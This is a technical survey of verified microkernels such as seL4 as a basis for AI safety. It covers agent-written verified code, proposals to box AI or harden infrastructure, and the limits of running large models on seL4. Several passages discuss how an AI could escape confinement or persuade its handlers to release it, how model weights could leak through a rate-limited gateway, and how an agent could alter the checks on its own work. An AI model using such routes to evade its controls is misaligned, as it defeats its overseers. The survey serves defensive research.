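### AI agents that write models, code and proofs

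The CH-47F engineers found it hard to write contracts, and INSPECTA now gives that work to language models, among other tasks. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) argue that it is folly to generate a "pile of code" that no developer understands. They want the AI to also produce a readable model and contracts, then run the verification tools and repair whatever fails.

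The team first gave the incubator requirements to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without special preparation. After 33 minutes and about 19 million input tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes), Codex had not finished a single block of contracts. It also confused SysML v2 with the older AADL. The team then extracted what it calls meta-rules from examples that already worked. One of these turns a sentence of the form "If X, then output Y shall be Z" into a contract that assumes X and guarantees Y = Z. The team keeps a rule only if enough of the contracts it produces pass the verifier within a fixed budget. If too few pass, people help refine the rule.

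With these rules, the agent produced more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of tables, figures and English text. It used about 4.9 million input tokens and took 25 minutes. In another experiment, the agent repaired the incubator's application code, correcting about 17 type errors. The code passed all the verification checks in under 20 minutes, with people giving only high-level approval.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a new product. The team labeled its recording of the failed attempt GPT 5.1 and its recording of the later success GPT 5.2, so the newer model may account for part of the improvement. The incubator example's contracts and code are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. The agent wrote code in Slang, a restricted form of Scala, and a verifier called Logika checked it. The team's next steps were to support Rust and Verus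 on seL4 and to run a test on a DornerWorks system.

John Hatcliff of Kansas State described a broader version at the seL4 Summit in September 2026. Agents in his team's framework can write models, contracts, code, tests and assurance reports, and HAMR can generate monitors that check the contracts while the system runs. The framework also specifies when people review the design and the properties to be proved.

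### What people still have to read

A verifier can check an agent's code without trusting the agent, because the proof fails if the code does not meet its contract, however plausible the code looks. Checks between components can also expose incompatible contracts, and Tahat and colleagues show the agent repairing one such mismatch.

But suppose the agent misreads the heater requirement and writes "heater = Off" in the contract, then writes code to match. The verifier will accept the code because it satisfies the contract. The random tests will pass and the run-time monitors won't report a problem, because HAMR generates both from the same contract. The incubator then won't warm a cold baby. A separate contract for the whole system, such as one about the baby's temperature, might reveal the error, but only if someone wrote it correctly.

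A person has to compare each contract with the original requirement. INSPECTA makes this easier by keeping contracts short and labeling each with its requirement's page number. An engineer can realistically read 40 such contracts, which takes much less effort than reading all the code and proofs.

The architecture model needs the same scrutiny, because HAMR configures seL4 from it. If an agent added a direct connection from the planner to the flight computer, HAMR would include it in the configuration and seL4 would allow the messages. Checking the model against a rule that all plans must pass through the geofence monitor would expose the mistake, but only if the agent could not also change the rule.

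## Proposals to build AI safety on verified kernels, 2014 to 2026

The engineers in CASE and PROVERS confined planning software that might be faulty or hacked. Since 2014, people worried about advanced AI have proposed verified kernels as a defence against software that might itself try to escape its confinement. Some want to confine a particular AI, an approach they call boxing. Others want to harden the world's computers so that no AI, whoever built it, can break into them.

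| | Boxing one AI | Hardening the world's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI runs | In a program on top of the kernel | On any machine that can send messages to the protected one |
| Who has to install the kernel | The developer of that AI | The owners of every computer worth attacking |
| What remains possible | Harm through the permitted channels, and harm by other people's AIs | Harm through access that owners grant, or that someone tricks them into granting |

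### A building block for autonomous systems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, took an early interest in seL4. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran it, interviewed Gerwin Klein in 2014 and asked how engineers could make highly autonomous systems safe. Klein said nobody had very good solutions yet, but called a verified microkernel "the perfect building block" for one approach, which is to build the safety property into the system's layout.

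He gave the example of a log file that no other component may overwrite. In a single large program, engineers would have to prove that every component with access to files never overwrites the log, or verify a complex file system. On a verified kernel, they can put a small filter in front of the file system and prove only that the filter rejects writes to the log.

For vehicles, Klein described a "simplex architecture" with two controllers. A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a simple, verified one watches whether it stays within safe limits. If it does not, the simple controller takes over and flies home or lands. Applied to an AI, this reasoning gives the basic argument for boxing:

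1. The kernel limits a program to the objects for which it holds capabilities.
2. The AI's only capability to anything outside its box leads to a checking component.
3. The checker passes on an action only if the action meets a safety rule.
4. Therefore the AI can cause only actions that meet the rule, however it works inside.

Klein himself pointed out the difficulty with step 3, which is that nobody can verify the safety of a system that can behave in truly unexpected ways. People would have to deal with such a system more as they deal with other people, he said. His partial answer was that a rule need not foresee every situation. For example, a self-driving car only has to know that something is in the way, not whether it is an animal, debris or a child. This approach works for a vehicle that can stop or land, but no similarly simple test identifies a damaging email.

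Klein also cited John Rushby of the research institute SRI, who separates the probability that a system is perfect from uncertainty about the world around it. As a simple illustration, let p be the probability that the system is perfect, w the probability that a perfect system still fails because of the world, and v the probability that an imperfect one fails. The total risk is

p·w + (1 − p)·v.

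Verification raises the probability that a system meets its specification. If the risk of harm is 60% when the system violates its specification and 50% when it meets it, raising that probability from 50% to 99% reduces the overall risk only from 55% to about 50%. If the risk when it meets its specification is instead 0.1%, the same improvement reduces the overall risk from about 30% to 0.7%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a kernel is a better target for proof than an AI's conduct. Keeping one program out of another's memory depends on little outside the machine, unlike giving good advice.

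### A boxed AI software stack

The most direct proposal to box an AI on seL4 is a single remark on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. In *[LINK] seL4, secure operating system kernel is being open-sourced*, a 2014 discussion, a contributor wrote that a provably correct version of Amoeba running on seL4 would be "the perfect base for a boxed AI software stack". Amoeba is an older operating system that makes a group of computers behave as one. The contributor recognised that seL4 needs a great deal of software on top of it, but did not explain which parts of the AI would go in the box or what the box would let out.

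Another reader objected that a proof shows only that seL4 works as specified, so the specification could still be insecure and side channels could remain. Someone replied that the proof still makes the attack surface vastly smaller, because only bugs in the specification remain. The reply is right about the benefit but leaves out the proof's assumptions and the unproved versions of the kernel, both of which have since turned out to hide serious defects.

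Muehlhauser had already made the objection in more detail in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), using examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone with an efficient way to break his encryption system could also factor large numbers efficiently, which mathematicians believe to be very hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message, an attack Rabin's proof did not cover. Others have broken encryption by studying error messages, power use or radiation. Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007 researchers published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof that contained an error nobody had noticed, and in 2009 another team showed how to break the scheme.

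Muehlhauser concluded that nothing can be "provably secure" in the strongest sense. He still favoured proofs, because they give more precision than any other method and can raise confidence in a system. He didn't expect anyone to verify an entire advanced AI, and suggested that engineers might verify only its top control layer.

His two worries apply to seL4 to very different degrees. When people check a proof by hand, mistakes accumulate. If they miss an error with probability ε at each step, and steps fail independently, a proof of n steps is sound with probability

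(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.1% and n = 10,000, that is about 1 in 22,000. Muehlhauser quotes a 2005 message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argues that machine-checked proofs avoid this problem because, if the logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. Gwern Branwen warns in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that proofs can support only limited confidence because they are unreliable. That limit is much less severe for a machine-checked proof like seL4's, but machine checking doesn't help if the specification omits an attack.

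### Why boxing the first AGI is not enough

In 2017 three authors from the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with future technologies, argued for hardening instead. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that surpasses humans at all intellectual tasks. Their argument runs:

1. Even if developers keep the first AGI in an impenetrable box, knowledge of how to build one will spread quickly.
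2. Some people will build their own AGIs and release them.
3. Those AGIs will often be able to find weaknesses in other computers and invent attacks.
4. Only the protections in those other computers will limit them, and these protections depend on the security of the platform underneath.
5. Therefore a world that is safe from AGI must already be safe from cyber attack.

The first step is open to doubt, because building an AGI might require so many specialised chips that few organisations could do it. But the slow spread of AGI would only postpone the problem. The conclusion is only that secure computers are necessary for safety, not that they are enough.

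Peterson and colleagues want developers to build many AGIs with different owners and goals, rather than one AGI with perfect goals. These AGIs would keep each other in check, as institutions do under a constitution, and secure platforms would enforce the rules for how they deal with people and one another. Least authority is one of six techniques they list for getting an agent to act as intended, along with choosing the agent carefully, inspecting its internals, explaining the request well, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. They argue that each technique can make up for weaknesses in the others.

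They call seL4 "our best example of an operating system kernel that seems to be secure". Their boldest claim is that formal security is "independent of the intelligence of the attacker", so people could build systems today that would still be secure against an AGI. The integrity theorem supports this because it covers every sequence of system calls, including those that only a superhuman attacker would think of.

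But the theorem rests on assumptions, as Peterson and colleagues acknowledge in the case of hardware. If every assumption holds, no attacker can break the proved property. Otherwise,

P(break) = P(an assumption is false) × P(the attacker exploits it, given that it is false).

An attacker's intelligence does affect the second factor. A weak attacker may never notice that the kernel mishandles a cache, while a very strong one might find the flaw quickly, so the second factor approaches 1 and safety depends almost entirely on the first. Engineers therefore gain more by removing assumptions than by relying on attackers to overlook them.

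Peterson and colleagues also addressed an objection from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that a superintelligence on secure, isolated hardware might persuade its handlers to release it. They thought it implausible that people would be so gullible, and proposed experiments to measure how gullible they are. A kernel proof cannot settle whether handlers would be persuaded, because their decision to release the system would be an authorised action.

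### Replacing the world's software

According to Peterson and colleagues, the main obstacle to hardening is adoption. Most of the necessary techniques, including capabilities, date from the 1960s and 1970s. But a multi-trillion-dollar body of software depends on systems that nobody can make secure, and hardly anyone will rebuild it from scratch.

Peterson and colleagues blame incentives more than ignorance. A small company faces greater dangers than hackers, such as running out of money, and attackers prefer bigger targets. By the time the company becomes a target, it can afford to manage its insecurity without fixing it. They report a rule of thumb that even a 3% increase in cost makes widespread adoption of a security mechanism very unlikely. They don't expect a disaster to change this. They think frightened organisations would respond to a major breach by putting more effort into the usual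 methods, because those count as best practice.

Peterson and colleagues propose replacing old systems through "genetic takeover", a term from biology. A new system grows inside the old one, works with it and competes in the same market, until people can gradually abandon the old system. Personal computers displaced mainframes this way. Building codes can bring about similarly gradual change by requiring owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes during other renovations. Boeing followed the same pattern when it retrofitted the Little Bird helicopter with seL4 step by step. Peterson and colleagues considered the software of the US electric grid the most urgent to upgrade, and they cite an estimate that an attack could cause up to $1 trillion in damage.

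The comparison with personal computers is not entirely encouraging, because personal computers let people do things that mainframes did not, whereas a secure kernel mostly prevents events that the buyer may never have experienced. Progress so far has come where failures do the most damage. A summary of Heiser's Foresight seminar lists cars, aircraft, defence and space as areas where developers use seL4. These are valuable starting points, but most involve products with a fixed purpose, and an AI could attack ordinary servers and laptops instead.

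Peterson and colleagues hoped that blockchains would provide another route, because thieves attack them constantly and insecure projects fail early. One of their own examples shows that a secure foundation, whether a blockchain or a verified kernel, will still run a badly written program exactly as written. The DAO was a program on the Ethereum blockchain that held its users' money. Ethereum ran it correctly, but the program had a known bug, and hackers took $60 million worth of Ethereum's currency. The Ethereum community then created a new version of the system in which the theft had not happened.

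Timing is also a problem, because companies will not pay for secure systems until attacks become much worse, but attacks on that scale could destroy the existing software before anyone has replaced it. In their later book, *Gaming the Future*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann find some hope in ransomware, which hurts one organisation at a time and gives each a reason to replace its software while the rest of the economy still works. This only helps if victims can buy secure replacements and choose to.

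### The proof and the red team

*Gaming the Future* bases its case for seL4 on the kernel's machine-checked proof and on the failure of a professional red team to make any progress towards finding an exploitable flaw. The authors argue that proofs and red teams have very different strengths and weaknesses, so success on both is strong evidence that the kernel is correct.

This reasoning is sensible, but the two pieces of evidence support each other less than the book suggests. The red team in DARPA's HACMS program tested aircraft whose kernels lacked a completed integrity proof. The claim that no other software has withstood such an attack is also wrong, because the program's first rebuilt quadcopter resisted the same red team without seL4.

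The value of the second test depends on which flaws it could have found. If a sound kernel would certainly survive the attack, then

odds of soundness after the test = odds before ÷ P(the red team fails, given that a flaw exists).

If a red team would miss half of all remaining flaws, finding none only doubles the odds that none exist. After a proof, the remaining flaws are mostly in hardware, timing and unproved code. The HACMS red team attacked from inside virtual machines, which relied partly on unproved code, but HACMS assumed that processors had no flaws. The test therefore adds almost no assurance against processor flaws beyond what the proof provides.

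The book also explains why a secure kernel is only one layer. Its authors picture risk as a grid, with a row for each program that might misbehave and a column for each resource it might damage. Least authority removes squares from the rows, and verification reduces the number of programs that might misbehave. If designers remove one ninth of the risk at each of n levels, from whole machines down to individual functions, the remaining share is

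(8/9)ⁿ.

That leaves about 70% after three levels and 9% after twenty. According to the paper, nobody knows the real quantities, and old software stops the process. A kernel can keep an old program from damaging other programs, but not from ruining its own data.

### Provably safe systems

The most ambitious proposal treats seL4 as an example to imitate. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They mention seL4 once, as a system that humans built and proved correct with "gargantuan effort". They say AI would have to produce such systems quickly and in large numbers to solve AGI safety.

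Tegmark and Omohundro's central idea is proof-carrying code. A program comes with a proof that it meets a stated standard, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. They cite a checker for general mathematics that is only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as people control the standard and the checker. They expect neural networks to discover useful methods, which other tools would then convert into ordinary code that a computer can verify.

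Some proponents of building AI safety on verified kernels are optimistic about AI-written proofs because a proof often splits into parts. If each of two parts takes n binary choices, searching for them separately means considering at most 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ possibilities, compared with 2²ⁿ for the whole. When n is 20, that is about 2 million instead of about 1 trillion. Kernels are poorly suited to this strategy because their parts depend closely on one another. Larger systems built on top of a kernel should divide more easily, since the kernel keeps their components apart.

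Tegmark and Omohundro want both hardening and confinement. They want hardening to stop outsiders from hacking into computers to steal or misuse powerful AI systems. They consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Such a guarantee would protect a model's weights against someone exploiting a software bug, but not against an employee with permission to copy them. They cite a similar case, in which Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model and its weights leaked within a week.

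To confine AI, Tegmark and Omohundro want GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, to run only programs that come with a proof of compliance. Control over GPUs, chip factories and supply chains could then also limit how fast the most advanced AI develops. A kernel alone could not enforce the proof requirement, because a machine's owner could install a different kernel. They therefore assign the checks to tamper-resistant hardware, alongside operating systems that run only proved code.

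Their argument that nothing else will work starts from a theorem by Kurt Gödel. If a theory T does not prove a statement φ, there is some situation in which T is true and φ is false:

T ⊬ φ ⟹ there is an M with M ⊨ T and M ⊭ φ.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if no one could prove, even from a complete description of a computer, that it never leaks a key, then the computer can leak the key in some circumstances. A sufficiently capable AGI may bring those circumstances about. They conclude that people need technology for which safety proofs exist.

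This argument is good for a computer but much weaker for a virus or a human society, because nobody has a complete theory of either. For these, φ may lack a proof simply because T leaves something out, and the dangerous situation M may never occur in reality. If T is wrong, a dangerous action can also have a valid proof of safety.

### Objections to proof as a route to AI safety

Critics have concentrated on the claims about the outside world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could rarely get data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. Omohundro replied on LessWrong that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces behind everyday phenomena, and that engineers have formal models built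 on it. Another participant answered that, in practice, nobody can use that theory to work out how water freezes without observing water.

This dispute hardly affects a kernel. seL4's proofs concern a program and a model of a processor, so they assume little about the physical world. The objection does matter for any attempt to prove that an AI's actions are harmless.

A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argued that the difficulty arises even with software alone, before biology is considered. It may be possible to prove that a program resists every attack on it, but it is much harder to prove that the program is no threat to others. It might send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a MySQL database server. To exclude this, the proof would have to cover every system on the internet that the program might contact.

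Omohundro answered that he mainly wanted to make infrastructure safe against attack by AI. This makes the proof easier, because the owner of a database can verify it without predicting what any AI will send. But it protects only databases whose owners have verified them, so slow adoption remains a problem. Someone else objected that an AGI could build its own hidden infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that hidden AIs were a potentially huge problem and expected the period before secure infrastructure was in place to be the most dangerous.

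Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool called Hypothesis, makes three objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*:

- Even small language models have billions of numerical parameters, far too many for verification tools to reason about usefully.
- A proof based on a model of the world only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality.
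- Verified software is useful but no substitute for work on AI safety, because it will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

Some of his strongest criticism is of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis machines that require a proof of safety. He says biologists do not even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. The objection about parameters does not apply to a kernel, which confines a model without examining its weights. Tegmark and Omohundro would also avoid that objection by converting what a neural network has learned into ordinary code. They argue that neural networks are special because of how they learn, and have no particular advantage once learning is over. The disagreement is over whether a large model contains methods compact enough to extract, or whether its ability is spread across billions of numbers with no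 simpler description.

Alfonseca and colleagues raised a more theoretical objection, using computability theory to argue that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will never take an unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), observes that popular summaries presented this as a refutation of safe design in general. If that were right, it would also undermine the established field of formal verification.

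Results of this kind concern a single procedure that must predict the behaviour of every possible program. A kernel instead checks each request when the program makes it and refuses any that the program's capabilities do not permit. Omohundro similarly argues that engineers can design a particular system so that a proof is possible, even though no verification method works for all systems.

### Guaranteed safe AI and other proposals since 2024

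Interest in proofs about AI grew after 2023, but the best-known research programs are not about kernels. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, defines a guaranteed safe system by three components: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should include all relevant future effects and, where feasible, assume too many rather than too few.

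A kernel could keep an AI from bypassing the verifier, but it could not supply any of the three components. The kernel's specification covers access to memory and devices, whereas the components might have to deal with a power grid or a disease.

Dalrymple had proposed the same combination of scientific world models and proofs at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out the research area behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In August 2026 ARIA moved that area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

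*Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads* (Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, 2024) proposes Bastion, a verified "operating system" for AI agents. This related project uses the language of operating systems and capabilities, but Bastion is not a kernel. An agent would write its commands as a small program in a restricted language, and a verified checker would reject any command outside the agent's permissions. In one example, an agent that manages conservation projects must not alter sensor data or reveal the location of rare animals to poachers.

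Bastion's designers want a second AI to narrow the agent's permissions for each task. If A is the set of permissions in the agent's normal policy and B is the set that the second AI wants to remove, the agent receives

A \ B, which is always a subset of A.

The second AI can therefore make the agent useless, but can never give it extra access. Omar and colleagues plan to use a separate secure environment for some checks while commands run. A verified kernel could provide part of that environment, although they do not propose seL4 for this.

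Two papers from 2026 name seL4 as a precedent. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* describes it as the most significant achievement in practical formal verification, but notes how much such work costs. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, named after an Anthropic model, argues that AI systems can now find and exploit weaknesses in infrastructure on their own. As a defence, it proposes checking the code of AI sandboxes before developers use them, following seL4's example "at a less complete level".

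The method is much less complete than seL4's functional correctness proof, which covers every behaviour of the verified code. It uses the automatic prover Z3 to look for certain kinds of arithmetic error. Any error Z3 finds is real within the mathematical model of the code. If Z3 finds none, the sandbox may still contain other kinds of bug, or arithmetic errors that the engineers did not think to model.

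Anjana Rajan of Atalanta also points out, in the abstract of her keynote for the 2026 seL4 Summit, that a system can remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proved. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) try to close one of the gaps by verifying the software that turns an AI's outputs into actions, but their guarantee excludes the sandbox, the operating-system kernel and the hardware underneath.

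## Running machine learning on seL4: Google's KataOS and the gap to large models

In October 2022 Google announced KataOS, an seL4-based operating system for machine learning, and Sparrow, a complete system that combines KataOS with secure hardware. A research team called AmbiML designed both for small models on low-power devices. A large language model or a coding agent needs graphics processors, many processor cores and a lot of Linux software, none of which KataOS supported. seL4 systems in 2026 still provide only some of this.

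### Machine learning on a small private device

AmbiML wanted to build "ambient" devices, which sense their surroundings all the time. People may not accept such a device at home unless they trust it with the images and sound it captures. Google's *Announcing KataOS and Sparrow* (2022) argues that security is usually added to a finished system, as a software feature or an extra chip, and that this is generally not good enough. The team designed the chip, the operating system and the machine-learning tools together, and tested them in a simulator before any chip existed.

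By 2023 the team had renamed the operating system CantripOS. In *CantripOS*, Tate-Gans, Leffler and Yick describe Matcha, a first version of Sparrow with three kinds of processor core. The security core starts first. It holds the device's flash storage and uses OpenTitan, an open design for a chip that checks software before running it. It loads seL4 onto the management core, which runs CantripOS. The third core, a machine learning accelerator, runs compiled models without an operating system.

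CantripOS divides its work among separate components, each with its own capabilities:

| Component | Task |
|---|---|
| MemoryManager | Gives out memory and takes it back |
| ProcessManager | Starts and stops applications |
| MlCoordinator | Loads models onto the accelerator, schedules them and returns results |
| SecurityCoordinator | Exchanges messages with the security core |
| SDKRuntime | Handles all requests from applications |
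| TimerService | Provides timers |

CantripOS treats applications as untrusted and gives them no direct access to the accelerator. To run a model, an application writes a request in a 4-kilobyte page of memory and lends that page to the SDKRuntime. It can request that a named model run once or at regular intervals. The MlCoordinator loads the model and handles the interrupt when the model finishes, and the application then requests the output. A malicious application can request models and read results, but it cannot reprogram the accelerator to read other memory.

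Developers fixed the set of components when they built the system, but the system could load and remove applications while running, which most seL4 systems of the time did not allow. Matcha had 4 megabytes of memory, and the team had to change the kernel to meet its goal of using 2 or less. During start-up, the root task and its packed copies of the components sit in memory alongside the running components, so the system briefly needs about 1.5 to 1.7 times as much memory as it does afterwards. The standard kernel never reclaims the memory that the root task itself occupies. With the modified kernel, the root task transfers its remaining memory and capabilities to the MemoryManager and suspends itself. The MemoryManager then revokes the capabilities to the memory that the root task occupied, which destroys the root task and frees the space. According to Google's *Memory footprint*, a release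 build occupied about 1 megabyte once running.

### What Google verified

The 2022 announcement called seL4 "mathematically proven secure" and KataOS's components "verifiably secure". In their later slides, Tate-Gans and colleagues list the kernel as "Not verified (yet)". The team had copied seL4's source in mid-2021 and then changed how it handles untyped memory. The management core was also a 32-bit RISC-V processor, while seL4's RISC-V proofs are for 64-bit ones. No seL4 theorem applied to the kernel CantripOS ran on, although most of that kernel's code was the same as in proved versions.

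The team wrote everything above the kernel in Rust, which prevents most memory errors with much less work than a proof. But a Rust program can still grant the wrong capability or return one application's results to another. The protection is also incomplete because low-level code sometimes has to switch off the compiler's checks. Tate-Gans and colleagues warn that one of their message mechanisms might cause undefined behaviour because it reuses a buffer that still holds received data.

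The design showed how to divide up a private device, but it did not yet protect recordings because several parts that mattered for privacy were unfinished. Secure start-up of seL4, the security core's cryptography and signed applications were still to be determined. Google described the SDKRuntime as "more a proof of concept than anything else", and a SensorManager to control the sensors was listed as future work.

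### What became of the project

The first code release ran only in simulation on 64-bit Arm and could not load applications. A developer explained on the seL4 mailing list (2022) that the kernel changes existed for only two platforms, and that others would have to help if seL4's maintainers wanted the changes in the main version. In November 2023, Google renamed the whole project Open Se Cura and released the rest of the code (*Project Open Se Cura Open Source Announcement*, 2023). Google reported a proof of concept for a low-power AI system, built with partners including the chip company VeriSilicon.

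The original GitHub repository became a read-only archive on 4 January 2024, according to a copy of AmbiML's *Project Sparrow*. Work did not necessarily stop then, because Google had moved the code to its own server. But later changes there added a different operating system, CHERIoT RTOS, for a new platform. CHERIoT RTOS relies on CHERI, a processor technology that checks the bounds and permissions of every pointer in hardware.

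Work on the accelerator continued after KataOS ended. Jon Peddie reports in *Coral NPU goes open source* that Google released the accelerator, previously called Kelvin, under a new name. Rutledge (2025), in *Coral NPU*, describes it as a design for watches, earbuds and glasses, and names Synaptics as the first company to put it into a production chip. He expects CHERI to isolate models and personal data, and does not mention seL4. A manufacturer could still run seL4 on the chip's other cores, since Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* does not restrict which operating system they run.

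### What a large model or a coding agent needs

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than 30,000 times Matcha's memory. A server runs such a model on graphics processors (GPUs), usually several at once. The GPU maker supplies the driver, which is large, partly closed and written for Linux or Windows. GPUs also use direct memory access, so seL4's proofs would require either a verified driver or an IOMMU. Outsiders cannot verify the driver without its source code, and the proofs do not yet cover the IOMMU. Heiser's group is working on a clean model for IOMMU support, according to a seL4 Summit abstract.

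Models too large for one machine also need fast links between machines. The network cards for these links often write data from one machine straight into another's memory, which raises the same problem.

Even starting seL4 on a server is awkward. Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality explains in another abstract that modern x86 servers hand over the processor in 64-bit mode, but seL4 is built to start in an older mode. On Arm, developers fix seL4's list of memory regions when they compile the kernel, but an Arm server reports its memory only when it starts. Schwyn proposes moving these decisions out of the kernel into a separate program that runs first.

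A coding agent needs less hardware if its model runs elsewhere, but it still needs a lot of software. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an agent that may install packages, run tests and download files dozens of times a minute. The programs it uses expect Linux, and nobody can list them in advance. The agent must also reach package servers and the model over the network. A fixed set of components chosen at build time suits a drone or a doorbell, but not this kind of work.

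### Linux in a virtual machine

The quickest way to run AI software on seL4 is to put Linux, the GPU driver and the model server together in a virtual machine. A program outside the virtual machine, called a virtual machine monitor, imitates the hardware that Linux expects. Heiser points out that each virtual machine on seL4 has its own monitor, which runs as an ordinary program, so an attacker who takes over one monitor gains only that monitor's capabilities. This holds only if the kernel's virtualisation code is sound, and the x86 code was not sound in versions 13.0.0 to 15.0.0.

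Inside the virtual machine, seL4 protects nothing. An attacker who exploits Linux or the GPU driver can read the weights and every user's questions. The kernel can still control the way out. Suppose the virtual machine has no network card, and can reach the network only through a small gateway component that limits how much it sends. If W is the size of the weights and r the permitted rate, copying them out takes at least

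W ÷ r.

Stealing 140 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes a second would take about 160 days. But a server that sends 1,000 users 200 bytes of text a second each needs 200 kilobytes a second, and at that rate the theft would take about 8 days. The kernel prevents Linux from bypassing the gateway, but the gateway would still have to enforce the rate limit correctly, and someone would have to notice the theft in time.

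Support for guests has improved. Earlier open-source monitors for seL4 mostly ran Linux. In a 2026 seL4 Summit abstract, Bill Nguyen of UNSW Sydney, where Heiser's group works, describes a new x86 monitor that he says runs modern Windows as well as desktop versions of Linux. Windows was harder to support because its code is closed and it relies on strict assumptions about the machine's firmware. An agent that operates desktop programs could use such a guest. Running a large model in one would also require the guest to control a GPU, which is a separate problem.

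### Native services and LionsOS

Developers can instead write services directly for seL4, using building blocks from LionsOS, a project of Heiser's group. Every driver, file system and network service is a separate program, and the designer decides at build time which of these programs may communicate. LionsOS also fixes its rules for sharing memory, processor time and network capacity in advance, and puts each rule in its own small module, which a designer can replace to change the rule.

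This simplicity makes the code much shorter. A second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Most other components have fewer than 500 lines. Heiser reports that, based on early attempts, verifying components of this size with automatic tools looks feasible. His group is also rewriting some of them in Pancake, a language it designed to make verification easier.

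LionsOS runs the seL4 project's website, so it can handle ordinary network traffic. In its example design for a shop till, the business logic is in Python and most drivers are native, but the graphics driver is an unmodified Linux driver running in a virtual machine. Since the designers reused a Linux graphics driver even for a till, a native driver for a data-centre GPU is a long way off. A small model that runs on the CPU would be far easier to port, because it needs little besides memory, its weights and arithmetic.

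With native services, the trusted code is small but includes more than the kernel. When several programs share a network card, a component called a virtualizer keeps their data separate, and a bug in it could mix that data. Drivers for devices with direct memory access must also be trusted unless an IOMMU restricts that access.

Carrels, a research platform built on LionsOS, addresses the fixed layout. In a seL4 Summit abstract, Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney describes it as a way to run microservices, small server programs that operators constantly start, stop and move between machines. Each service runs in something like a container, with its own memory and a limited set of capabilities. Zhu reports low overhead in preliminary tests, but the abstract gives no figures. Of the work on seL4 in 2026, Carrels comes closest to what model-written code needs, because a supervisor could create a container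 for each task and destroy it afterwards. It would still not run ordinary Linux programs unless someone ported them or put Linux inside a container.

### seL4 inside a confidential virtual machine

Many AI companies rent their computers from cloud providers, whose software can normally read everything in a customer's virtual machine. A confidential virtual machine prevents this by having the processor encrypt the machine's memory and keep the key from the provider's software. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP.

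Most confidential virtual machines run Linux, so a flaw in Linux can expose the data that encryption is meant to protect. Alexander Weidinger of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC proposes running seL4 in these machines instead. In a 2026 poster abstract, he reports that his team has replaced two large start-up programs with a minimal one called qboot and is adding remote attestation, which lets a customer check the software before sending it any secrets.

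This arrangement protects the guest from the host, but boxing an AI requires the reverse. It could help keep model weights from a cloud provider, and seL4 could also separate the components inside the virtual machine. But a model server there would lack GPU drivers and Linux software, as it would on any other seL4 system. None of seL4's verified configurations is for a confidential virtual machine, and the customer has to trust AMD's processor and firmware completely.

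| Option | What seL4 keeps apart | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Linux and GPU driver in a virtual machine | The virtual machine and everything outside it | For the weights, all of Linux and the GPU driver. For the boundary, seL4's unproved virtualisation and IOMMU code |
| Native services on LionsOS | Each service from the others | Virtualizers, and drivers of any device that the IOMMU does not restrict |
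| seL4 in a confidential virtual machine | Components inside the guest | The processor's encryption and firmware, and the start-up program |

In all three cases the kernel itself and the hardware are trusted too, and the proofs cover the kernel only on a single core.

### Measured overheads

Dividing a system into isolated programs costs time, because the programs have to go through the kernel to reach each other. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2027), in *safeL4*, a paper for a conference next April, measured what a program spends to use one kernel object on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. The total was 379 processor cycles, or about a quarter of a microsecond:

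| Step | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Switching into and out of kernel mode | 139 |
| Finding the capability in its table | 58 |
| Decoding it and checking its rights | 66 |
| Everything else | 116 |

Xu and colleagues propose avoiding much of this by running everything in one memory space and relying on Rust to keep programs apart. Their prototype's basic operations were 1.9 times as fast as seL4's on average. But the Rust compiler and libraries become part of the trusted computing base, and every isolated program must be written in safe Rust. The existing programs a coding agent uses therefore can't be isolated this way.

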